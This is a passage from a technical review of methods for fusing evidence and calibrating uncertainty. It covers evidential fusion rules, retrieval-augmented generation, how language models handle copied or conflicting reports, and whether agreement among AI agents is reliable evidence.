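In the conflicting case, all three rules give each hypothesis a probability of 50%. They differ in whether the uncertainty mass gives any warning.

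They also differ when the networks agree. Averaging evidence, like averaging forecasts, does not raise confidence when a second view agrees with the first. Suttorp and colleagues chose averaging for their drone detector because they considered cameras that observe the same scene to be dependent. But the cameras' errors are dependent only if something such as fog misleads both, and a shared scene alone does not guarantee that.

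With more than two views, discounting favours the majority. If two views indicate "military" and a third indicates "civilian" with equal confidence, discounting keeps 27% of the belief from each of the first two and only 7% from the third. That would be a mistake if the first two were copies of each other.

### What later tests found

Bezirganyan and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty mass could identify conflicting samples. They created conflicts by replacing one view of a sample with one from a different class, such as another kind of object. The score below is the probability that a random conflicting sample receives a higher uncertainty than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

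| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Averaging | Discounting, then averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalTech (objects) | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| HandWritten (digits) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| PIE (faces) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Scene15 (places) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Averaging was designed to handle conflict, but on four datasets it was close to chance at telling conflicting samples from normal ones. On the face dataset, both older rules usually assigned less uncertainty to conflicting samples than to normal ones. Discounting did much better where the separate networks were confident. On the bird and place datasets, at least one network was already uncertain, so the measured conflict stayed low even after the swap. The choice of rule hardly affected accuracy.

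Suttorp and colleagues then tried discounting on the drone videos, where they did not create any conflicts. Using both cameras raised their accuracy score to 0.670, from 0.604 with thermal video alone and 0.598 with colour video alone. But discounting made no measurable difference compared with plain averaging, because the cameras almost never conflicted. This is partly because the drone is present in most frames, and partly because the system treats a camera that detects nothing as providing no evidence. That rule stops a blinded camera from cancelling out a working one, but it also discards useful information, since a clear picture of an empty sky is evidence that no drone is there. The fused uncertainty had a low expected calibration error of 0.057, but the data contained almost no conflict, so we can infer little from this result about calibration when the cameras disagree.

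### How artificial the conflicts are

Most evidence that these methods handle conflict comes from conflicts that researchers created. Xu, Si and colleagues added random noise to some test samples and, in others, changed one view so that it no longer matched the correct label. On the face data, their method's accuracy fell from 95% on normal samples to 84% on altered ones, while that of Trusted Multi-View Classification fell from 92% to 62%. On the bird data, their method's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 76.5%. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs images of digits with recordings of people saying them. The benchmark adds noise to the images of 1, 5 and 8 and to the recordings of 0, 6 and 7, including in the training data. A network can therefore learn which input is unreliable for each digit, but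 real sensors can't be relied on to fail in such a regular pattern.

Many of the "views" also come from the same source. The six views in HandWritten are six sets of features describing the same digits, and the two in CalTech come from running two image-recognition networks on the same pictures. Blurring a picture therefore degrades every view of it. Swapping in a view from another picture creates a conflict between two clear views that each support a confident prediction, which is the easiest kind to detect. It does not imitate a decoy that fools one sensor and partly fools another.

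Training can make real conflicts harder to see. Xu, Si and colleagues, like Bezirganyan and colleagues, penalize disagreement between views when training on normal samples, so that a network's own mistakes don't create false conflicts. But the penalty applies whether or not the shared answer is right, so it may also train the networks to make the same mistakes. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) has the network learn the discounts during training, which can work only if the training data contain the kinds of failure that will occur in use.

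None of these datasets includes a correct value for the uncertainty, so the tests can show that uncertainty rises when somebody tampers with a view, but not whether it rises by the right amount.

### Does the uncertainty mass measure ignorance?

Even for a single input, critics doubt that the uncertainty mass means what its name suggests. A network's ignorance about a familiar kind of input should shrink as it trains on more examples. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that with several common training methods it does not. These methods reward correct predictions and add a penalty, with a weight λ, for moving away from a state of no evidence. The best the network can do is to output total evidence of 1/λ for every familiar input, however many examples it has seen. The uncertainty mass is then

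u = K / (K + 1/λ)

With two hypotheses, u is 0.17 if the engineer sets λ to 0.1 and 0.02 if λ is 0.01. In experiments, accuracy improved as the training sets grew, but the measured uncertainty barely changed.

This matters for fusion because the amount of evidence determines how much each view counts. Suppose an image network trained with λ = 0.01 predicts "military", and an intercept network trained with λ = 0.1 predicts "civilian". If both behave as the theorem describes for clear-cut inputs, they output evidence of 100 and 10. Averaging the evidence makes "military" 89% probable, only because the networks were trained with different values of λ.

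The penalty in Trusted Multi-View Classification leaves out evidence for the correct class, so this exact formula does not apply to it. But removing the limit on evidence creates the opposite danger. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that minimising evidential training losses drives the distribution towards a single point, which would mean no uncertainty. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), a network also learns nothing from examples for which it outputs zero evidence, although these are the ones it most needs to learn from.

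Evidential networks are nevertheless good at recognising inputs unlike those they trained on, and *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers consider them the state of the art for such tasks. Shen and colleagues attribute this success to the networks' tendency to output a large total for familiar inputs and a small one for unfamiliar inputs. The networks are therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though u does not measure ignorance. To measure ignorance, Shen and colleagues train many networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one final network to reproduce the spread of their answers. This method performed among the best in their tests, and its uncertainty did shrink with more data, but it takes much more computing.

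Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the method by giving u a narrower meaning. They show that u tracks uncertainty about the class probabilities for one input, assuming that the trained network is right. It leaves out uncertainty about whether training produced the right network, and they accept that u therefore does not fall to zero with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* cites a more modest defence, that evidential learning is a useful heuristic and not an exact measure. Both defences are reasonable, but neither establishes that u is calibrated. It may rank cases from safer to riskier, but a value of 0.1 has no fixed meaning until somebody compares it with a record of outcomes.

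### From sensors to documents

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) applies the same mathematics to retrieved documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. EvidentialRAG retrieves five passages and has a small language model, Llama 3 8B, score how strongly each supports each possible answer. It converts the scores into belief and uncertainty masses and fuses them with a rule that moves 60% of any conflict into the uncertainty mass. For the image and intercept networks above, this rule would give an uncertainty of 0.50. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, answers if the uncertainty is below 0.35, reports that the sources disagree if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if it is 0.65 or higher.

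Hossain and colleagues tested this on questions from the CRAG benchmark whose retrieved passages were unreliable or contradictory. With Dempster's rule, 45.6% of responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, and the expected calibration error was 0.195. With the 60% rule, these figures fell to 34.8% and 0.122. Yager's rule, which moves all the conflict into uncertainty, worked about equally well. These results are better evidence than the sensor tests that the treatment of conflict affects calibration, though an error of 0.122 is still large.

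Corrective RAG, the strongest competing system, made unsupported claims in 45.3% of its responses. EvidentialRAG did better partly because it abstained more often, in 39.2% of cases compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG. If abstentions contain no unsupported claims, then 57% of EvidentialRAG's actual answers contained them, compared with 60% of Corrective RAG's. But abstention cannot explain the whole improvement, because with higher thresholds EvidentialRAG abstained in only 28.4% of cases and made unsupported claims in 32.1%.

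As with Yager's rule, the order of the passages can change the outcome. If two passages support answer A and one supports answer B, each with a belief of 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.54 when the passage for B comes last, and the system reports a disagreement. When that passage comes first or second, the uncertainty is 0.19, and the system answers A.

EvidentialRAG also treats every passage as equally reliable and counts copies as separate evidence. Five copies of one mistaken article, each leaving 0.4 of the belief uncommitted, would together leave only about 0.01 uncommitted. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding source credibility and provenance in future work.

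## How do language models weigh copied and conflicting reports?

EvidentialRAG uses a language model to score each passage and a formula to combine the scores. Most systems have no such formula. Instead, the model processes all the reports at once and outputs an answer, sometimes with a probability. Whether that probability is calibrated depends partly on how well the model estimates its own accuracy in general, and partly on how it handles reports that share a source or contradict each other.

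### Overconfidence on hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied with difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 59%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

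The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' stated probability averaged 34% for a one-year margin, when the actual probability was 10%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, when the actual probability was 92%.

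Language models, like people, show what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, which arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In the extreme case of Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose by about one point for every point of added difficulty, as it would if the model's stated confidence did not vary with difficulty. The five models that reason before answering were much better calibrated. Their expected calibration error on LifeEval averaged 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six.

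The overall 9-point gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a harder mix would have widened it. Contradictory reports usually make a question harder, so we should expect more overconfidence when sources disagree. But these questions did not require a model to combine reports from several sources.

### Six reports with an exact answer

Shao and colleagues tested that skill directly, using simulated cases with an exact posterior. Each case has an unknown fact with two possible values, two sources, and three reports from each source. In terms of buildings, one source might be a photograph that three analysts interpret, and the other an intercepted call that three translators summarise. The photograph points to the right answer with probability a. Each analyst misreports what the photograph shows with probability e, independently of the others. A report is right if both steps go right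 or both go wrong:

r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

In the main test r was always 65%. What varied was how much of the error came from the source and how much from the people reporting on it, and therefore the correlation between two reports on the same source:

| Correlation | Source is right | Report misstates the source | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them |
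|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.91 |

A weight of 1 equals the evidence from one independent report. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, the probability that all three analysts report "military" is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387 if the building is military, and 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135 if it is civilian. The likelihood ratio is 2.87, compared with 1.86 for one report and 6.4 for three independent ones. The three correlated reports are therefore worth log 2.87 / log 1.86 = 1.70 independent reports. The earlier formula for correlated measurements slightly overstates this, at 1.88.

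If the analysts split two to one, their reports together carry exactly as much weight as one report. One "military" report and one "civilian" report cancel each other out, regardless of what the photograph shows, leaving only the third.

Suppose the prior odds are even, the correlation is 0.3, and all three analysts and two of the three translators report "military". The exact posterior is 84%. Treating all six reports as independent gives 92%, and counting one "military" report from each source gives 77.5%.

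### Why two models were nearly exact and others were not

Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 such cases. The prompt stated the prior, the whole process with its error rates, the correlation, and the source of every report. Without further help, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in 2,974 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975.

With all those figures in the prompt, the task is a calculation like the one above, and both models reasoned before they answered. The two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, ran with reasoning switched off, so the experiment did not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the model. A follow-up suggests that working through the steps matters. Haiku could still write visible text before its answer, and on a subset of 998 cases it was within 0.1 points of the exact posterior 375 times. With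 a new prompt that barred it from showing its reasoning, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and it was that close only 75 times. The second run also took place later, so the prompt may not explain the whole change.

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. Even when the correlation was 1, it counted three reports on one source as almost three independent ones. In that case, if both sources point to "military" and the prior odds are even, the exact posterior is 77.5%, but Haiku's average weights imply about 97%. Double counting cannot be the only cause, because Haiku also overweighted independent reports. Shao and colleagues calculated a statistic that is zero for any model that ignores the stated correlation and 0.43 for the exact posterior. Opus and Sol both scored 0.43. Haiku scored 0.22, with a margin of error that includes zero, so it may have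 ignored the correlation.

Luna, by contrast, updated too little. More than half of its answers repeated the prior, and on average it moved only about 28% as far in log-odds as the evidence warranted. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, resembled Haiku. When three agreeing reports were fully dependent, and so should have counted as one, Qwen gave them the weight of 3.4 independent reports and Gemma the weight of 5.5.

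### Why "count each source once" can hurt

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as 65% reliable and ignore the rest. This table shows the mean squared distance from the exact posterior:

| Correlation | A program that counts every report | A program that counts each source once | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with the instruction |
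|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case, so their error rose from almost zero to that of the program that counts each source once. When the reports were independent, that put them about 21 percentage points from the exact posterior (the square root of 0.0441). In the earlier example of six independent reports of "military", the instruction discards four reports and makes the models underconfident, lowering the answer from the correct 97.6% to 77.5%.

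The instruction increased Haiku's error when dependence between the reports was weak and reduced it when dependence was strong, removing nearly all of it at the highest correlation. Luna improved when the reports were independent, although it matched the rule in only one of the 415 cases where the rule's answer differed from the prior. The instruction seems to have helped Luna by moving its answers away from the prior, though not to the figure the rule required.

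The harm from counting each source once also depends on how the rule picks the one report. Taking the majority view of each source's three reports, instead of the earliest report, would cut the error for independent reports from about 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues calculated this but did not ask a model to follow the rule. They did test a gentler note, which told models that copies add nothing, that the process determines what other reports from the same source add, and that they should neither over-count nor under-count. The note did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but at full dependence it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction.

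These results show what models can do when told exactly how dependent the reports are. Real reports do not come with that figure, and often no one knows which of them share a source. In another follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld the error rates and the correlation and described the dependence only in words, as one of four levels. Opus then came within 0.1 points of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when given the figures. The misses are not necessarily mistakes, because the full-information answer depends on the withheld figures, but they show that the near-perfect results relied on those figures. The prompt also still identified the source of every report. Without such information, no method can reliably distinguish copies from independent reports, as the impossibility theorem showed.

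### Copies in news reports

Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used a program to search 200,000 English articles for near-identical text, and it linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The real share is probably higher because many near-copies were outside the sample. Most of the copies they checked came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated content.

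They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. None of the models could know the answer, and without any report they accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how many false claims they accepted after reading reports from invented news outlets:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
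|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note did not significantly change this. Llama's acceptance depended on the number of outlets, and it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept significantly more claims when they were repeated in identical copies, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Rewording is easy, so Gemini's resistance to identical copies offers little protection against a single source posing as several.

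These true-or-false verdicts can exaggerate the change in a model's belief. If a model assigns a claim a 45% probability after one report and 55% after three copies, its verdict flips although the probability has risen only ten points. The table therefore shows that copies push models in the wrong direction, but not how overconfident they become.

### Splitting one report into several

A system can create the same problem with text that contains no copies. Systems often cut retrieved documents into separate records before a language model reads them. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) took 160 words supporting one side of a disputed question from a single document and presented them in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised four small open models' preference for that side by 10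 to 33 percentage points. Merging four texts from separate sources into one record reduced the preference by 9 to 32 points.

Liu and colleagues measured how probable each model found two prepared answers. In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, splitting 160 words into four records shifted these probabilities more than lengthening a single record from 40 words to 160. A control with equal numbers of record slots, headers and tokens showed an effect in the same direction, so extra formatting cannot explain the result. The models' stated confidence might have shifted by a different amount, but an engineer who changes the length of the records may still unintentionally change how much weight a model gives a source.

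Some texts have the opposite problem, in which many weak passages outweigh a few strong ones. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Count Evidence, Not Sentences*, studied long social media posts, where background, quotations and concessions surround the few sentences that reveal the writer's opinion. A language model judges each sentence separately, and a formula called tempered evidence fusion adds up the log-odds after multiplying each by a weight:

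w = 1 − H(p) / log K

Here K is the number of possible answers and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all answers are equally likely. With two answers, a sentence at 95% gets a weight of 0.71 and a sentence at 55% gets 0.007. In a plain sum of log-odds, 15 sentences at 55% would outweigh one contrary sentence at 95%, but with these weights it would take more than 1,400.

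The formula was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the best of three simpler methods, across five models and two languages. It also had the lowest calibration error when Wu and colleagues tested calibration on one of the models. But it weights each sentence only by the model's confidence in it, so three copies of a sentence count three times. If the model is overconfident about a difficult sentence, the formula increases that sentence's influence.

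### Recognising a shared source without using it

A model may correctly identify that two reports share a source and still count them as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real medical publications. In one example, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model reads the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then might see either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of a separate trial called ARISE. Only the ARISE report can independently confirm STRIVE's result.

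When Krishna and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which publication came from an independent study, it answered correctly in all ten attempts. When they asked it in a separate conversation to assess the evidence for the drug, it wrongly marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. In two further examples, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four of five attempts. After the researchers added study identifiers and an instruction to combine publications by trial, it made no such mistakes and still credited the independent trial.

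That instruction groups the publications but, unlike the one that harmed Opus and Sol, does not tell the model to ignore all but one of them. A later analysis of a trial can add useful detail even though it is not a second trial. The evidence is thin because it comes from five drug questions, and repeating a question shows only how stable the answer is. Other models gave mixed results. The test also recorded whether GPT-5.5 called a publication independent, which does not show how much its confidence in the drug rose.

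### When reports contradict each other

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap between knowledge and use when sources disagree. They gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources support opposite answers. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged. They also varied the order of the reports in the text. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the models' choices:

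| Model | Correctly names the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of changing the text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 44 |

In a choice between two answers, a source that is right half the time provides no evidence. If nothing else favours either answer, a model should therefore choose the one from the source with the better track record, and swapping the track records should reverse its choice. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the better source, but this never affected its choice. The order of the reports influenced Qwen3.5-27B far more than the track records did. The scenarios contain other clues, such as when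 events took place, so Zhang and colleagues do not mark any particular choice as correct. When they added a trusted record that settled the question, all seven models in the table chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

Telling a model how to weigh sources can help. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B an organised list of the evidence, then added a rule for weighing it. The rule increased the effect of swapping the records by 39 and 47 points, but barely increased it for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

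Schuster and colleagues (2026), as cited by Metales and colleagues, found that language models prefer institutional sources, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this preference.

When reports contradict what a model learned in training, the model usually keeps its earlier belief. Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro three differently worded reports of each claim. It accepted 31% of false claims about things it knew and 41% of genuine changes to known facts. Keeping its earlier beliefs led the model to reject most of the true updates as well as most of the false claims.

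A model that must choose one side cannot report the conflict, and its choice does not show whether the conflict lowered its confidence. Shao and colleagues' cases allow this to be checked, because many contain sources that disagree. Suppose again that the correlation is 0.3 and all three analysts report "military". If two of the three translators switch from "military" to "civilian", the exact posterior falls from 84% to 61%. Opus and Sol were nearly exact in almost every case, so their confidence must have fallen by about the right amount when sources disagreed. But they had the error rates needed to calculate it, and a reader of two contradictory documents seldom does.

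### Why the results differ

Results for closely related models suggest that the way a prompt describes dependence between reports matters, as well as the model's ability. GPT-6.1 Sol handled dependence almost perfectly when the prompt gave it as a number. Zhang and colleagues described it to GPT-6 Sol in words that showed whether two reports came from the same observation. This changed the model's choices by 42 points in one set of scenarios and by less than one point in another. The model may still have accounted for the shared origin in the second set, because discounting a report can lower its confidence without changing its choice if one side already has much better evidence.

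The results also depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims after one report, but none after three copies with a note that they came from one source. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning against the claim. But when Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note. That is a reasonable response to an unconfirmed report about an unknown person, and the model could not give it in the true-or-false format.

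Training can improve a model's use of provenance. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on reports with a record of which ones repeated earlier reports. The training penalised a model for changing its answer when a report only repeated old evidence, and for changing it by the wrong amount in response to new evidence, regardless of any earlier repetitions. The researchers compared this with ordinary training on the correct probabilities.

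After ordinary training, eight repetitions of old evidence shifted Qwen's answer by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. The new method reduced the shift to 0.09, which would move it from 50% to 52%. Phi-4-mini improved by a similar amount. The two models' errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% and 44%, so they had not simply learned to ignore later reports.

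Huang and colleagues supplied the record of repetitions and treat finding it as a separate problem. Metales and colleagues' results show how difficult that problem is. Their program for detecting near-identical text found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the rewrites that three language models each produced from 200 articles. A test that compares names, numbers and other details in two articles detected 81% to 91% of those rewrites. It detected only 17% of the pairs of articles that journalists had written from the same agency story or press release, because the journalists usually added names and figures of their own.

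## Is agreement among AI agents evidence?

Many systems put the same question to several AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions and sometimes its own documents, and assign more confidence to an answer when the agents agree. For example, businesses increasingly use language models to grade other AI systems, and Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that businesses often use a panel of models to do this.

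Agreement is evidence only if agents agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose two agents each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, make errors independently, and pick among the wrong options at random. They will both give the right answer to 64% of questions and the same wrong answer to 1.3%, so an answer they share will be right 98% of the time. Real agents fall short of this because they learned from much the same text, often read the same documents, and can pass errors to one another in discussion.

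### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used existing records of 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions on the Helm leaderboard. On average, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

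Some of this matching may occur because certain wrong answers seem plausible regardless of the text an agent learned from. The cause makes little difference for fusion, since a wrong answer that every agent is prone to give is still a shared source of error.

Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. On Helm, other things equal, two models' answers matched about 2 percentage points more often if the models came from the same company, and about 5 points more often for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model. The best models from rival companies therefore tend to share the mistakes they still make. Shared mistakes also affect grading, because a model marks another model's wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

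In the two-agent example, a 60% match rate lowers the reliability of a shared answer only from 98% to 96%. The loss is larger if the agents also fail on the same questions, which Kim and colleagues' measure excludes by design. If both are wrong on 12% of questions, instead of the 4% expected from independent errors, a shared answer is right only 91% of the time.

Newer models show the same pattern. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open models, mostly from 2025. On mathematics problems that several of them got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also asked models to choose A, B, C or D in response to 10,000 strings of random characters. No choice was right, yet some pairs of models made choices with a correlation as high as 0.35, so shared knowledge cannot explain all the agreement.

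They then collected 25 answers from each of five models, or 125 votes per question, on four sets of yes-or-no questions. None of the five voting rules, including those that gave more weight to confident answers, consistently beat a single answer. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The sample was small, and the exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Still, when most voters tend toward the same wrong answer, adding votes makes the wrong result more certain.

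### Eight identical answers

Some systems poll a single model several times instead of using different models. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical system that takes eight answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. If the answers differ, it looks for more evidence and asks again. The table shows how often all eight answers agreed at the first attempt, and how often they were then wrong:

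| Test | Questions with eight identical answers | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

Unanimity among AI agents carries information. On MedQA, immediate agreement was wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for agreement that took four rounds to reach. But unanimous votes of eight agents were right 87% of the time on one test and 21% on another, so estimating the probability that a unanimous answer is right requires a record of the agents' accuracy on similar questions.

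Wang and colleagues tried to expose false agreement by retrieving documents with arguments against the unanimous answer and asking the model again. Across the first three tests, the majority abandoned 14% to 26.5% of wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The changes depended on the documents, since an instruction to play devil's advocate without them changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers.

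Even so, this is a weak filter, because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. In a MedQA test with neutral instructions, the documents overturned 12 of the 100 wrong answers and about 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6%). Discarding all of these would reduce the error rate only from 13.4% to 12.4%. A stricter version also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, with a threshold set using questions with known answers. It kept answers to only 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

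### When every agent reads the same thing

Shared documents cause double counting even if the agents never communicate. In addition to its simulations, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* tested language-model agents, using more than 20,000 model calls. The agents extracted information from invented documents, and a formula then combined their reports as if they were independent. The resulting intervals contained the truth 94% of the time with one report on one document, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document.

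The agents also tended to misread a document in the same way, with a correlation of 0.72 between their reading errors. By the earlier formula for correlated estimates, 32 such readings reduce reading error only as much as 1.4 independent readings would. When the same number of reports came from up to 16 separate documents, the overconfidence disappeared.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* tested a program that groups reports by similarity and found that the groups did not reveal which reports shared a document. Changing how alike the reports looked changed the average number of groups by 1.4, but quadrupling the number of original sources changed it by only 0.04. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes using provenance instead. Two records count as independent only if each traces back to a recognised original source and they share no such source. This prevents several summaries of one article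 from counting as corroboration. But two summaries of separate articles pass the test even if the same model wrote both and misread both in the same way.

Adding a reviewer may not help if the reviewer reads the same material. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave agents feeds of accurate posts that suggested a rumour but did not establish it. Individual agents accepted more than 65% of the rumours in 12 of the 14 models tested. A majority vote of five agents still accepted 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the group of models. A judge model that read the feed and all five agents' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. Across four models, agents' decisions became 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate when they were given the result of a separate check of whether any single post directly supported the claim.

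### What gets lost in discussion

Discussion could let agents correct one another, but they need new information to share. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, cite a proof by Choi and colleagues that, under a simple model of belief, debate among agents with identical evidence does not change their expected accuracy from one round to the next. Agents with different evidence have more to gain, provided the important facts are not lost during the discussion.

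AI agents can move toward agreement while important facts drop out of their discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 1,754 discussions about ethical dilemmas and news stories. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, and the agents then exchanged messages for three rounds. By the end, their positions had moved closer together, but 21.7% to 72.4% of the important facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the topic and who could talk to whom. GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the important facts about news stories when they talked to each other, but only 19.2% when each worked alone for three rounds, so most of the loss came from the interaction.

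A fact missing from the last round of messages may still be in an agent's instructions, but a person who reads only the conclusions won't see it. To test whether the conclusions were also worse, Wan and colleagues gave groups of agents moral questions that a single model had answered correctly with all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. Discussion may not have caused all of these errors, because the agents started with only some of the facts and with assigned positions.

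Mixing models probably did little by itself to preserve facts. After three rounds, a team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 60% of the important facts about news stories, compared with 36% for a team of three GPT versions. But single-model teams of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 32%, 65% and 72% respectively, an average of 56%, so most of the mixed team's advantage probably came from having two members that lose fewer facts.

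Discussion can also spread one agent's error. When one agent received false information about a news story, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained it. GPT-4.1, the model used in these groups, had identified every falsehood when it had the full article.

Sometimes agents never mention the decisive facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts a test from social psychology in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to one of the sites, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents must combine these facts to see that the bridge is unsafe.

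Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The tasks were designed to mislead, so these figures do not show how often ordinary discussions fail. But the agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 3.7% to 92.6% when every agent had to disclose everything in its first message. They reached 80% when each agent had to share only one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

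Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

### What a probability leaves out

A simpler design has each agent report only a probability, which a formula then combines. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show when this works. If the agents' private evidence is conditionally independent, once any evidence they all share is taken into account, the exact posterior for n agents is

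correct odds = (product of the agents' odds) / (odds from the shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹

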